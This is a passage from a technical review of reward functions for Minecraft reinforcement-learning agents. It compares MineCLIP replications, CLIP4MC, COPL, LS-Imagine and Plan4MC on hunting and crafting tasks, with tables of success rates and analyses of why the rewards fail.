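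The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 91.5% alignment with people, which is the average F1 over the six headings, with 100 for creativity and 84 for task progress. It leaves out pairs that people considered tied or equally bad, which are probably the hardest to judge. When GPT-4o and the players rated single videos instead of pairs, their ratings correlated at 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The players' ratings correlated with each other at 0.83 and 0.69, so GPT-4o agreed with the players almost as closely as they agreed with each other.

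Newer models still have trouble with close cases. *BlenderWorld* (2026), a benchmark for 3D modelling outside Minecraft, compared three judge models with people on 147 pairs of creations. The best, GPT-5.6-terra, agreed with the human majority on 83% of all pairs, but on only 69% of those with similar scores.

*MineExplorer* (2026) still cites MCU for its automatic evaluation. *MineAnyBuild* (2025) has 4,000 building tasks and evaluates creativity among other abilities. According to an online summary, its judge is GPT-4.1. The agents that Zheng and colleagues tested had not trained on GPT-4o's grades, so their results are not circular in the way MineCLIP's were. But MCU's software also lets researchers use the grades as a training reward, and anyone who does will need a different judge for the final test.

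Other recent benchmarks avoid a learned judge by choosing goals that a program can check. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) collects goals from players and pairs them with simple automatic checks. Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) do the same for construction in *MineCEraft*, with 723 instructions written by experts. An agent can't raise its score on such checks through persuasion, but the instruction has to state what the program will check. "Build a haunted house with zombie inside" leaves most of that unstated. A program can detect the zombie, but it would need a definition of "haunted".

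## When the agent watches the target instead of approaching it

Later tests of the official MineCLIP reward contradict the original results on hunting. Fan and colleagues' agents killed the cow in 83.5% of test episodes, but agents that Jiang and colleagues trained on the same reward did so in 11.6%. Two members of that team, Jiang and Lu, got 3.8% in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a method called COPL. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) got 1% in *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction*.

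The table compares the success rates in percent:

| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Jiang and Lu | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 84.1 | – | – |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 73.2 | – | – |
| Combat spider | 80.5 | 82.7 | – | – |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 | 57.4 | – | – |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 28.5 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Hunt a pig | – | 1.5 | 2.3 | – |
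| Hunt a chicken | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Jiang and colleagues' agents did better than the original ones on five of the six shared tasks, and far better at shearing. Their training code can clearly use the official reward, so a general fault in the code would not explain the result for the cow.

The 11.6% is also an average over four runs, and nearly all of it comes from one of them, since the standard error is 11.1, almost as large as the average itself. One agent must have killed the cow in about 45% of episodes, and the other three in around 1% or less.

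### Differences between the experiments

The three experiments with the most detail differ in several ways:

| | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Jiang and Lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal sentence | hunt a cow | hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword | hunt a cow on plains with a diamond sword |
| Tasks per agent | four | one | one |
| Animals nearby | cow, sheep, pig | cow | cow, sheep, pig |
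| Weight of the MineCLIP reward | 1, according to Jiang and Lu | 0.1 | 1 |
| Success bonus | unclear | 100 | 100 |
| Self-imitation | yes | no | no |
| Memory | previous action only | recurrent network | recurrent network |

Some of these differences should have helped the later agents. Their recurrent network can carry information between steps, so they could in principle remember where a cow had gone. They also had a more convenient set of actions. At each step they chose one of 12 movements and camera turns and, separately, whether to attack, use their tool or do neither. An agent that chooses at random therefore uses its tool about 67 times in 200 steps, compared with about twice in the original experiments. One use is enough to shear a sheep, so this more frequent tool use is a likely reason for the rise from 12.1% to 73.2%.

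Both later teams left out self-imitation because PPO alone already performed well in their experiments, but this probably hurt their results. One run in four learned to hunt, which suggests that early luck mattered a great deal, and self-imitation makes a run less dependent on luck. Self-imitation can't fully explain the original result, since Fan and colleagues' agents killed the cow in 0.3% of episodes when trained with self-imitation and only the success bonus. The original agents may have succeeded because they combined self-imitation with the MineCLIP reward. None of these papers tests this, although repeating the later experiments with self-imitation would be enough to do so.

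The amount of training may also matter. Both later teams stopped after only a million steps, or ten of the 100,000-step rounds that Fan and colleagues used.

Jiang and Lu's 3.8% probably understates what the official reward can do. They gave it a weight of 1, but Jiang and colleagues had found that 0.1 worked better in most of their trials with the same bonus. For their own reward, Jiang and Lu tried three weights on cows and sheep and kept the best. Their episodes also ended after 200 steps instead of 500, which left less time for a chase.

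The two papers aren't independent replications either. They share two authors, and their agents have the same actions and a similar network. Cai and colleagues are a separate team, but their paper doesn't describe how they trained MineAgent, so their 1% is hard to compare with the other results.

### Animals that run away

All three later papers attribute the problem to the MineCLIP reward, which rises when the animal comes into view but doesn't rise reliably as the agent gets closer. Jiang and Lu observed that agents trained on this reward tend to stare at the target from a distance.

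A cow, sheep or pig runs away after the first hit, and the agent has to catch up with it to hit it again. If the reward is about the same at three blocks as at ten, the agent has little reason to chase it. This matters less for spiders and zombies, which come to the agent, and for milking, which takes a single use of the bucket.

Chickens don't quite fit this account, because one hit can kill them. Jiang and Lu point out that chickens are small and therefore hard to aim at.

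Both papers from Jiang's group credit the observation about distance to Cai and colleagues, who did not measure the reward at different distances. They trained MineAgent separately on collecting a log, hunting a cow and hunting a sheep, and it succeeded in 0%, 1% and 1% of episodes. They attributed the failure to an inconsistent reward and gave, in brackets, the example of a reward that is not consistently higher when the agent moves closer. In their tasks the agent often had to search for the target first, so it could have failed even with a reward that worked well at close range.

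Cai and colleagues' own solution uses no reward. They had an existing Minecraft agent play many episodes, kept those in which it happened to complete one of their goals, and trained a new agent to copy the actions. In these recordings, the number of steps left until success is known at every moment. The new agent learned to predict this number from what it saw and used the prediction to choose its next action. On four tasks in the plains, its average success rate was 55% with the prediction and 35% without it. The number of steps left measures progress directly, unlike a YouTube transcript or MineCLIP's loss.

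Cai and colleagues also used MineCLIP's image encoder to process images for agents trained by imitation. These agents killed the cow in 26% of episodes, compared with 46% for agents with a small image network trained from scratch. They adjusted only a small part of the MineCLIP encoder's weights, so more thorough training might have narrowed the gap.

### How closely the reward follows distance

Jiang and Lu call the MineCLIP reward "uncorrelated" with distance in their main text, but measurements in their appendix contradict this. They ran trained agents for 10,000 steps on each of four hunting tasks and recorded the true distance to the animal, the MineCLIP reward and their own reward. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers and is −1 if the reward always rises as the distance falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

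| Animal | MineCLIP reward | COPL reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | −0.374 | −0.704 |
| Sheep | −0.585 | −0.701 |
| Pig | −0.460 | −0.761 |
| Chicken | −0.544 | −0.835 |

The MineCLIP reward is moderately correlated with the agent's distance from the animal. However, Jiang and Lu set the distance to infinity whenever the animal was out of sight, so a reward can correlate with this distance just by detecting whether the animal is in view.

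A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Take a reward that is 1 when the animal is in view and 0 when it isn't, with no information about distance at all. Its rank correlation with distance depends only on how often the animal is in view:

| Share of steps with the animal in view | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 95% | −0.38 |
| 90% | −0.52 |
| 80% | −0.70 |

These values cover the whole range that Jiang and Lu measured for MineCLIP. The MineCLIP reward may therefore carry almost no information about distance once the animal is in view, although the measurements don't prove this. Repeating the calculation using only steps with a visible animal would settle the question. The COPL reward correlated more strongly on the same steps, so it must contain some information that the MineCLIP reward lacks.

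Jiang and colleagues made a similar measurement with the animal's apparent size. In 5,000 steps of "hunt a cow", they estimated how much of the picture the cow filled and rescaled the sizes to bring out differences between small ones. The Pearson correlation between size and the official reward was 0.62, so size accounts for about 38% of the variation in the reward. That leaves a lot of variation that has little to do with how near the cow is. One step forward changes the cow's apparent size only slightly, and this other variation can easily hide the effect on the reward.

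### The agent that looked at the sky

An agent that stares at the right animal is at least in a position to approach it. Jiang and colleagues' chicken-hunting agents were not, because they kept looking at the sky.

Jiang and colleagues blamed transcripts that don't match the video. They don't report the reward for pictures of the sky, so we can only infer from the agents' behaviour that it was high. This is plausible because the match probability depends only on how the goal compares with the negative prompts. Suppose a picture of empty sky has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with "hunt a chicken" and 0.18 with each of three negative prompts. All four are poor matches, but at a scale of 100 the goal gets 71% of the probability. The DIRECT reward is then 0.46, slightly more than the 0.45 earned by an agent shearing a sheep in the earlier example, which used the same scale.

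A small, meaningless preference can therefore produce a large reward, and the agent can look up at the sky at any time. A negative prompt such as "look at the sky" would probably have removed this reward.

### CLIP4MC: training on clips with a visible target

CLIP4MC keeps MineCLIP's network and reward formula but changes the training to make the score rise as the target gets larger in the picture.

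The first version of *CLIP4MC* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2023) listed three things that a reward should reflect: whether the target is in view, whether the agent is doing the right thing to it, and how far the task has progressed. It addressed the second of these by adding a motion encoder, which takes pairs of frames at several intervals and detects movement between them. The final score was the average of two cosine similarities, one between the sentence and the usual clip vector and one between the sentence and a motion vector. The later version dropped the motion encoder and concentrated on progress.

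Jiang and colleagues began with the data, making new transcripts with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They used another program to add punctuation, so that each text consisted of whole sentences with 10 to 35 words. As in the original procedure, every text had to name something from the game. They cut 16 seconds of video around the middle of each text and divided it into three parts where the scene seemed to change. They kept the part that best matched the text according to the official MineCLIP.

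This gave them 1.28 million pairs, and they kept 640,000, the same number as in the original set. They first chose clips in which the object named in the text was large, then filled any remaining places with the clips that had the highest MineCLIP scores.

To estimate an object's size, MineCLIP changes the last layer of the image encoder, which normally combines information from all 160 squares of the picture. Without that step, each square keeps its own vector, which can be compared with the vectors for object names. A square counts as "cow" if that word matches it better than any other on the list and the cosine similarity is high enough. The object's size is the area of the smallest rectangle around the largest connected group of such squares.

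The method works better than one might expect from a model that was never trained to locate objects. Jiang and Lu tested a similar version on 14 screenshots with 24 objects. It found 22 of the objects, while Grounded SAM, a general-purpose detector, found 14.

### Swapping the labels of distant targets

An object looks larger from nearby, so its size in the frame can serve as a measure of the agent's progress toward it. If the agent halves its distance to a cow, the cow takes up about four times the area. Jiang and colleagues first tried giving less weight to training pairs in which the target looks small. This didn't work, because training still pulled those clips toward their matching text and pushed mismatched pairs apart.

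They then swapped some of the clips on purpose. Before each comparison, there is a certain chance that the right clip changes places with a random clip from the batch, so that the model learns from a wrong pair. The chance depends on the size of the target:

$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5 \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{s}{0.02},\ 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the share of the picture that the rectangle around the target covers.

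Suppose a player says "there's a cow, let's get some milk" while the cow is still far away and its rectangle covers two of the 160 squares. Then $s$ is 0.0125, and the chance of a swap is 0.5 × (1 − 0.625), or about 19%. After a swap, the model has to match the sentence with some other clip, perhaps of a lava lake.

The loss is lowest on average if the model's confidence equals the frequency with which the pair is right. For this clip that is 81% instead of 100%, so the model learns to give it a slightly lower score. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

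| Squares covered | Share of the picture | Chance of a swap | Best share for the right clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 34% | 66% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 19% | 81% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 3% | 97% |
| 4 or more | 2.5% or more | 0% | 100% |

The 50% limit keeps the right pair at least as common as a wrong one, even for texts about actions with no visible target, such as digging a hole.

Once the cow covers four squares, swapping makes no further difference. Halving the distance makes a cow cover four squares instead of one, so the method mostly helps the agent get from far away to a medium distance. This is useful because the agent most needs guidance when the target is far away, but swapping doesn't reward the last few steps.

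### What CLIP4MC changed

Jiang and colleagues compared CLIP4MC with the official weights and with a model trained on their cleaned data without swapping. These are the success rates in percent over four runs, with standard errors:

| Task | CLIP4MC | Cleaned data only | Official MineCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.5 ± 2.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 73.2 ± 1.8 |
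| Combat spider | 85.8 ± 0.9 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 82.7 ± 2.5 |
| Combat zombie | 70.4 ± 8.3 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 57.4 ± 3.7 |
| Hunt a cow | 39.8 ± 2.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 11.6 ± 11.1 |
| Hunt a sheep | 45.9 ± 7.2 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 |
| Hunt a pig | 30.6 ± 8.4 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 26.1 ± 3.5 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

As the diagnosis predicts, CLIP4MC raises the average over the four hunting tasks from 10% to 36% but makes almost no difference to milking and shearing. Cleaned data alone brings the hunting average to 20%. The small standard error for the cow also means that all four CLIP4MC runs learned something, whereas only one did with the official reward. The correlation with the cow's apparent size also rose from 0.62 to 0.81, although this comparison favours CLIP4MC because it learned from sizes estimated in the same way.

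Jiang and colleagues trained their own two models for 20 passes through the data and then chose the versions with the best results in agent training. They didn't select the official weights this way, which makes the comparison with those weights less fair. With so much variation between runs, picking the best of several versions can raise the scores by luck alone. This doesn't affect the comparison between their two models, but the errors there are large too. The evidence for swapping is strongest for the cow, where the gap is 22 points.

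To find out which part of the data cleaning mattered, they also trained one model without the preference for large targets and another on randomly chosen clips from the original collection:

| Training clips | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cleaned | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 |
| No preference for large targets | 80.7 ± 1.1 | 73.6 ± 1.5 | 12.1 ± 12.0 |
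| Random | 81.7 ± 1.0 | 68.5 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 2.6 |

After a million steps, the differences are small or uncertain. Cleaning mainly made the agents learn faster. Halfway through training, agents with the fully cleaned model sheared the sheep in 47.5% of episodes, compared with 21.7% for agents with the random-clip model.

The same models were also tested on retrieval with 4,096 clips. The model trained without the preference for large targets ranked the right transcript in its top ten 37.9% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the fully cleaned model. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the better retrieval model gave the worse reward. But that model also did slightly better at shearing, and the difference for the cow is much smaller than the errors. Their figures support the weaker claim that retrieval accuracy isn't a reliable guide to how useful a reward will be.

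### COPL: rewarding a large target in the centre of view

Jiang and Lu went further and gave up the comparison between clip and sentence altogether. Their method, COPL (CLIP-guided Object-grounded Policy Learning), uses MineCLIP only to find the target in the current picture. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reads the instruction and names the object that the agent has to aim at. For "collect beef" it answers "cow".
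2. The modified MineCLIP compares each of the 160 squares with that name and a list of other words, and gives the probability that the square shows the target.
3. Squares that match another word better get the value 0. Of the rest, those with a probability above 0.2 get the value 1 and the others 0.
4. Each square has a weight that is highest in the centre of the view and lower towards the edges. The reward is the average of value times weight over all squares.

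The list of other words includes "sky", so a view of empty sky should earn nothing.

The weight for a square in row i and column j is

$$k_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-5.5)^2}{2\sigma_1^2} - \frac{(j-8.5)^2}{2\sigma_2^2}\right)$$

Here 5.5 and 8.5 mark the centre of the grid, and σ₁ and σ₂ are a third of its height and width. A target at the middle of the left or right edge counts for about 37% of one in the centre. In their experiments, Jiang and Lu multiplied the result by 5 before adding it to the success bonus. For a cow in three different positions, this gives:

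| Position of the cow | Squares covered | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Far away, at the edge of the view | 2 | 0.02 |
| Far away, in the centre | 2 | 0.06 |
| Near, in the centre | 24 | 0.67 |

The agent gets more reward for turning towards the cow and about eleven times as much again for walking up to it. The centre weights also help because the agent can only hit what is under the crosshair in the middle of the screen. When Jiang and Lu put two of each animal in the field, agents with the centre weights killed a cow in 67.0% of episodes, compared with 14.5% without them. Without the weights, an agent gets the most reward by keeping both cows in view, so it doesn't approach either.

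The hunting results are much better than with the MineCLIP reward:

| Task | COPL reward | MineCLIP reward | Success bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 71.3 ± 9.7 | 3.8 ± 4.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 68.8 ± 25.3 | 5.3 ± 2.9 | 2.5 ± 3.0 |
| Hunt a pig | 58.3 ± 7.8 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 29.5 ± 10.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |

The unfavourable weight for the MineCLIP reward can hardly explain gaps this large. Even with a better weight, longer episodes and no other animals, Jiang and colleagues got 11.6%, far below 71.3%.

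The paper also reports results for two variants of COPL, one without the noise filter and one that rewards only changes from step to step. These results are identical to those for two unrelated rewards, including the variation between runs. This looks like a copying error, so the results can't be used as evidence about either variant.

With COPL, the agent still has an incentive to watch the cow. Once the cow fills about a quarter of the view, the agent earns roughly 1 point per step, which over a long episode adds up to as much as the 100-point bonus for killing it. But the best place to watch from is now right in front of the cow with the crosshair on it, where any attack will hit.

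### What COPL gives up

COPL's reward doesn't depend on the verb in the instruction. "Milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" produce the same map of the cow and the same reward, so only the success bonus differs between them. MineCLIP's reward is at least meant to distinguish the two. Jiang and Lu accept this loss of generality in return for better results, and they trained separate agents for hunting and harvesting.

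In exchange, their agents can hunt new animals. Jiang and Lu trained a single agent to hunt cows, sheep, pigs and chickens, and gave it the map as an input instead of the goal sentence. The map highlights the target whatever the animal is, so the agent can approach and attack a llama as it would a cow. The agent successfully hunted llamas, horses, spiders and mooshrooms (red cows with mushrooms on their backs), none of which were targets in training, in 48% of episodes on average. Agents with a text input managed about 12%. Fan and colleagues' agents, which also took text, had killed a pig in only 1.3% of episodes without further practice.

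The method needs an object to aim at, so it is unsuitable for goals such as "build a house". Jiang and Lu tried it on "dig a hole", with "hole" as the target. The agent trained with it stood in the hole and kept digging downwards. An agent trained on the MineCLIP reward tended to remove one block, then stand beside the shallow hole and look at it. Jiang and Lu consider both reasonable readings of the instruction, but the second agent behaved much like one that watches a cow from a distance. This raises doubts about what behavior counted as success in the 91.6% success rate that the original paper reported for this task.

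### LS-Imagine: scoring an imagined approach

In *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep the complete goal sentence but change the video MineCLIP compares it with. Their agent, LS-Imagine, takes a single picture and zooms in on one part of it in 16 stages, producing a clip that looks roughly like a video of someone walking up to that spot. If MineCLIP gives the clip a high score for "cut a tree", there is probably a tree there.

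The zoom ends on a window 15% as wide and 15% as tall as the full picture. Repeating it at 9 positions across and 9 down gives 81 clips, whose scores form a map of which places are worth approaching. This also reduces the mismatch between MineCLIP's training clips and the agent's own footage, since the 16 frames now show a whole approach instead of a fraction of a second. However, the enlarged pictures are blurred, and a real walk would change the angle of view.

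Scoring 81 clips of 16 frames at every step would be far too slow, so Li and colleagues calculated the maps for 2,000 pictures per task and trained a smaller network to predict the map from a picture and the goal. As in COPL, the reward is the map's average, weighted towards the centre. The agent receives this reward in addition to the ordinary MineCLIP reward and the success bonus.

LS-Imagine also uses the map to imagine further ahead. It builds on DreamerV3, the agent from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which learns to predict what will happen next and practises on its own predictions, typically 15 steps at a time. If a tree is 60 steps away, the agent will not reach it in any of these imagined sequences. When the map has a pronounced peak, LS-Imagine can jump ahead in its imagination to standing in front of the target.

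To learn such jumps, the agent uses the zoomed-in picture as the view after the jump. It then measures in real play how many steps pass before its view earns at least as much map reward as the zoomed-in picture, and how much reward it collects on the way. With these two numbers it can estimate what a distant tree is worth now.

Li and colleagues trained agents on five tasks for a million steps each. These are the success rates in percent:

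| Task | LS-Imagine | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a log | 80.6 | 53.3 |
| Fill a bucket with water | 77.3 | 55.7 |
| Harvest sand | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| Shear a sheep | 54.3 | 25.1 |
| Mine iron ore | 20.3 | 16.8 |

The advantage is large for logs, water and sheep, but only about three points for sand and iron ore. The published table has no margins of error, so those two small differences may be due to chance. Performance fell when Li and colleagues removed either the jumps or the map reward, and the map reward mattered most early in training.

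Li and colleagues also report that the map can point in a useful direction when the target isn't visible, for example into a hillside when the goal is to mine ore. Neither CLIP4MC's size estimate nor COPL's map is designed to do this. The evidence is a few example pictures, though, and they expect the map to fail in scenes unlike those in MineCLIP's training videos.

None of the five tasks involves hunting. Trees, water, sand and ore stay where they are, and a sheep doesn't run away from a player with shears. Li and colleagues' results therefore show that an agent can use MineCLIP to find and approach a target, but not whether LS-Imagine would keep up with an animal that flees after the first hit.

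## Crafting chains and other long goals

Fan and colleagues did not test whether MineCLIP could teach an agent to craft, since their agents had no crafting or inventory actions. The evidence comes from two later projects. In *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared MineAgent with their own agent, Plan4MC, on 40 tasks, most of which involve crafting. MineAgent almost always failed at the crafting tasks. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) built another crafting agent, DECKARD, in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* Plan4MC and DECKARD both learned to make tools, but only after their designers had divided the work into short pieces.

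### From bare hands to a stone pickaxe

Players need each grade of pickaxe, from wood through stone to iron, to mine the material for the next, as *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025) explains. Even the stone pickaxe takes six stages from bare hands:

| Stage | Change in the game's records | Change in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Break three logs | Logs in the inventory | Bark close up, then a gap in the trunk |
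| Craft planks and sticks | Planks and sticks replace the logs | None, apart from icons in the item bar |
| Craft and place a crafting table | Crafting table nearby | A table in front of the agent |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | Wooden pickaxe in the inventory | A pickaxe in the hand, once the agent equips it |
| Mine three blocks of stone | Three cobblestones in the inventory | Rock, with a pickaxe in front of it |
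| Craft the stone pickaxe beside a crafting table | Stone pickaxe in the inventory | A grey pickaxe in the hand, once the agent equips it |

Suppose the goal is "craft a stone pickaxe". The pickaxe does not exist until the last action, so during the first five stages MineCLIP compares the goal with video of trees, planks and rock. The score can rise during these stages only if the video resembles what players have on screen when they talk about stone pickaxes. Many of those players are probably looking at rock with a wooden pickaxe in hand. If so, the score would be low at the tree and high at the rock face, and an agent that reached the rock would be rewarded for staying there. Scoring a recording of a player making a stone pickaxe would test this.

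The score also depends only on the latest 16 frames, about a second of play. Yuan and colleagues estimate that getting a single cobblestone from scratch takes thousands of steps. By the time the agent is mining stone, the frames in which it broke the logs no longer count toward the score. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), on rewards from vision-language models, uses MineCLIP[attn] for long visual tasks and still scores only the latest 16 frames.

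MineCLIP's input doesn't include the inventory. Two agents might face the same rock, each holding a wooden pickaxe. One also has three cobblestones and two sticks and only needs to craft, while the other has nothing else. Their pictures differ only in the item bar's icons, so their rewards will be nearly the same. A program could tell them apart because MineDojo provides the inventory as a separate observation. Fan and colleagues' policy network doesn't receive the inventory either, so their agent would have had to guess when to craft, whatever the reward.

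Crafting also looks different in the simulator, because MineDojo's one-step crafting skips the menu that YouTube viewers see. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020) notes the same of MineRL. MineCLIP may therefore have learned from YouTube to associate crafting with a menu that never appears in the agent's footage.

A reward that follows the chain has to use the game's records. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses such a reward for the longer chain to an iron pickaxe. It gives points for twelve kinds of event, including 1 point for a log, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 4 for a cobblestone, 20 for a stone pickaxe and 30 for the iron pickaxe. Each kind of event has a cap, such as four logs or three cobblestones, so the agent can't keep earning points by felling trees. The maximum total is 140 points, and an agent that has just made its stone pickaxe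 has earned up to 60. Several of the rewarded events, such as making planks and sticks, barely change the picture.

### What a better reward would not solve

Even that reward stays at zero until the agent breaks its first log, which an untrained agent rarely does. Yuan and colleagues found that a random policy on open plains got about 5 blocks from its starting point in 500 steps, while the nearest tree is usually more than 20 blocks away.

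An agent next to a tree has another problem. Breaking a log by hand takes about three seconds, or 60 steps, and the damage disappears if the player stops. Suppose an untrained agent attacks in a third of its steps, chosen independently. The chance that it attacks 60 times in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{60} \approx 2 \times 10^{-29}$$

and it also has to keep its view on the same block. Training has to make attacking much more likely before the agent gets any wood at all.

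Yuan and colleagues also trained agents to harvest logs from different starting distances. The agents succeeded in 44% of episodes when a tree was close by, but never when trees were at the ordinary distance. Both groups had a reward designed for the task, so the difference was due to distance alone.

These difficulties make it hard to interpret an agent's failure on a crafting task. The reward may have given the agent no guidance along the chain, or the agent may never have reached the point where it needed guidance. A fair test of the reward would start the agent at each stage of the chain, with the right items in its inventory, and check whether it learns to reach the next stage.

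### How Plan4MC divides the work

Plan4MC uses separate skills for finding things, for handling them and for crafting.

The agent uses two policies to find things. One proposes where to go next based on where the agent has been, and the other walks there. The first gets a point for every new 10 × 10 patch of ground the agent visits, so it learns to cover a wide area, whatever the target is. When the simulator's lidar detects the target, the agent walks up to it. In 500 steps, this search takes the agent about 18 blocks from its starting point, more than three times as far as random movement.

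Once the agent is close to its target, a manipulation skill takes over. Yuan and colleagues trained these skills with PPO and self-imitation, in short episodes that mostly began near the target. They used the DIRECT formula with 31 negative prompts, which they drew from other MineDojo tasks. But MineCLIP was not part of the reward for every skill:

| Skill | Reward added to the success bonus | Success in training | Success within longer tasks |
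|---|---|---|---|
| Place an item such as a crafting table | MineCLIP | 98% | 77% |
| Milk a cow | MineCLIP | 50% | 71% |
| Shear a sheep | MineCLIP | 27% | 26% |
| Hunt a cow | MineCLIP, distance and hits | 21% | 27% |
| Hunt a sheep | MineCLIP, distance and hits | 30% | 16% |
| Harvest a log | Distance | 56% | 33% |
| Mine cobblestone | Distance | 47% | 26% |
| Dig for ore | Depth | – | – |

Yuan and colleagues found that MineCLIP's reward helped with many skills but was not enough for more complicated ones. For hunting, they added one reward for getting closer to the animal and another for hitting it, with 90 points for a hit on an animal in the centre of the view. For logs and cobblestone, they did not use MineCLIP. Instead, the agent gained 2 points for every step within 1.5 blocks of the target and lost 2 points for every step in which the lidar could not detect it. This encouraged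 the agent to stay in front of the block while hitting it. For ore, they rewarded the agent for each new depth it reached on the way down and each new height on the way back up.

The skills that provide the materials for a stone pickaxe are trained without MineCLIP's reward, but they still use its image encoder to process the agent's view.

Crafting needs no training, since it takes one action once the agent has the ingredients. To put the skills in order, Yuan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write an entry for each of 55 skills, listing the items it uses up, the items it needs but keeps, and the items it produces. They found six mistakes and corrected them by hand. The entry for a stone pickaxe lists three cobblestones and two sticks, which the agent uses up, and a nearby crafting table, which it keeps. A search algorithm starts from the goal and looks up the entry for each missing item,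 then for that item's ingredients, until it reaches something the agent can do immediately.

The agent runs the search again after every skill, using its current inventory. If it fails to get a log, the next plan begins with finding a tree again. These retries matter because the skills are unreliable. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of success, an agent gets three logs in its first three attempts only 4% of the time, but gets at least three in ten attempts 70% of the time.

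### MineAgent on the same 40 tasks

For the comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained MineAgent on each task separately with PPO, self-imitation and the MineCLIP reward. They used 7 million steps per task, as many as Plan4MC used for all its skills combined. The training code also executed crafting actions for the agent whenever the search algorithm found that one was due.

The tasks form four groups of ten. These are the average success rates in percent, including three reduced versions of Plan4MC:

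| Agent | Wood | Stone | Ore | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineAgent | 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Plan4MC | 41.7 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 32.0 |
| Plan4MC without the finding skill | 18.7 | 9.7 | 24.3 | 17.0 |
| Plan4MC with only one plan and no retries | 18.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Plan4MC's skills with ChatGPT as planner | 26.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 24.7 |

The agent began the stone-pickaxe task with a tool, which made the start easier than in the chain from bare hands, and had up to 10,000 steps. MineAgent never succeeded, and Plan4MC succeeded in 17% of 30 test episodes. Yuan and colleagues also show Plan4MC making an iron pickaxe from bare hands, with an initial plan of 117 steps, but they give no success rate.

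In the animal tasks, MineAgent succeeded only at short ones. It got wool in 50% of episodes, milk in 46%, mutton in 35% (slightly better than Plan4MC's 33%) and beef in 33%, and made a carpet in 6%. It never made a bed, a painting or an item frame, and it never cooked meat.

The rates for beef and mutton are also relevant to the dispute about hunting. In later tests of the official MineCLIP reward, agents killed a cow in 1% to 12% of episodes. Yuan and colleagues' agents got beef in a third of episodes, even though the cow could start up to 30 blocks away. These agents used self-imitation and trained for seven times as long as those in the two best-documented later tests. This fits the suspicion that leaving out self-imitation, or stopping early, made the reward look worse than it is.

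### Where the gap comes from

Plan4MC's lead over MineAgent on wood, stone and ore is far too large to be chance, but the two methods differed in many ways. MineAgent had to learn an entire task in one long episode, often with the target far away. Plan4MC trained its skills in short episodes near their targets, and its search relied on lidar. The rewards also differed, most of all for logs, cobblestone and ore, where the gap in success is largest.

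In the simplest wood task, making a stick, the agent has to find a tree and break one log. The training code then crafts the planks and the stick. MineAgent succeeded in 0% of episodes, so it must have failed to get the log. Because it didn't reach the later stages, we can't tell from this result whether MineCLIP's reward can guide an agent through them. Yuan and colleagues likewise attribute MineAgent's failures to exploration, particularly the long series of attacks needed to break a block.

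The reduced versions of Plan4MC give more specific evidence because they use the same trained skills. Removing the finding skill halves the success rate on wood tasks and cuts it by two thirds on stone tasks. Without retries, the agent completes none of the stone and ore tasks. Using ChatGPT to plan instead of searching the graph reduces the success rate on ore tasks from 26.7% to 3.0%, but has much less effect on animal tasks, where most plans have fewer than ten steps. Finding targets, retrying and ordering the steps correctly all contribute, and a different reward would not provide any of them.

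On animal tasks, Plan4MC without its finding skill averages 17.0%, about the same as MineAgent's 17.1%. MineCLIP supplied at least part of the reward for both. Plan4MC's other advantages therefore make little difference to the average when the agent has to use the same skill to find animals and to handle them.

Two further experiments would isolate the effect of the reward. One would train MineAgent on the same tasks with rewards for logs, planks and other items instead of MineCLIP's score. The other would train Plan4MC's log and cobblestone skills with MineCLIP's reward. Yuan and colleagues did compare rewards for milking a cow, and both MineCLIP's reward and a distance reward helped PPO learn. But milking is a short task with a visible target, the kind of task on which MineCLIP already had its best results.

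### DECKARD: a separate policy for each material

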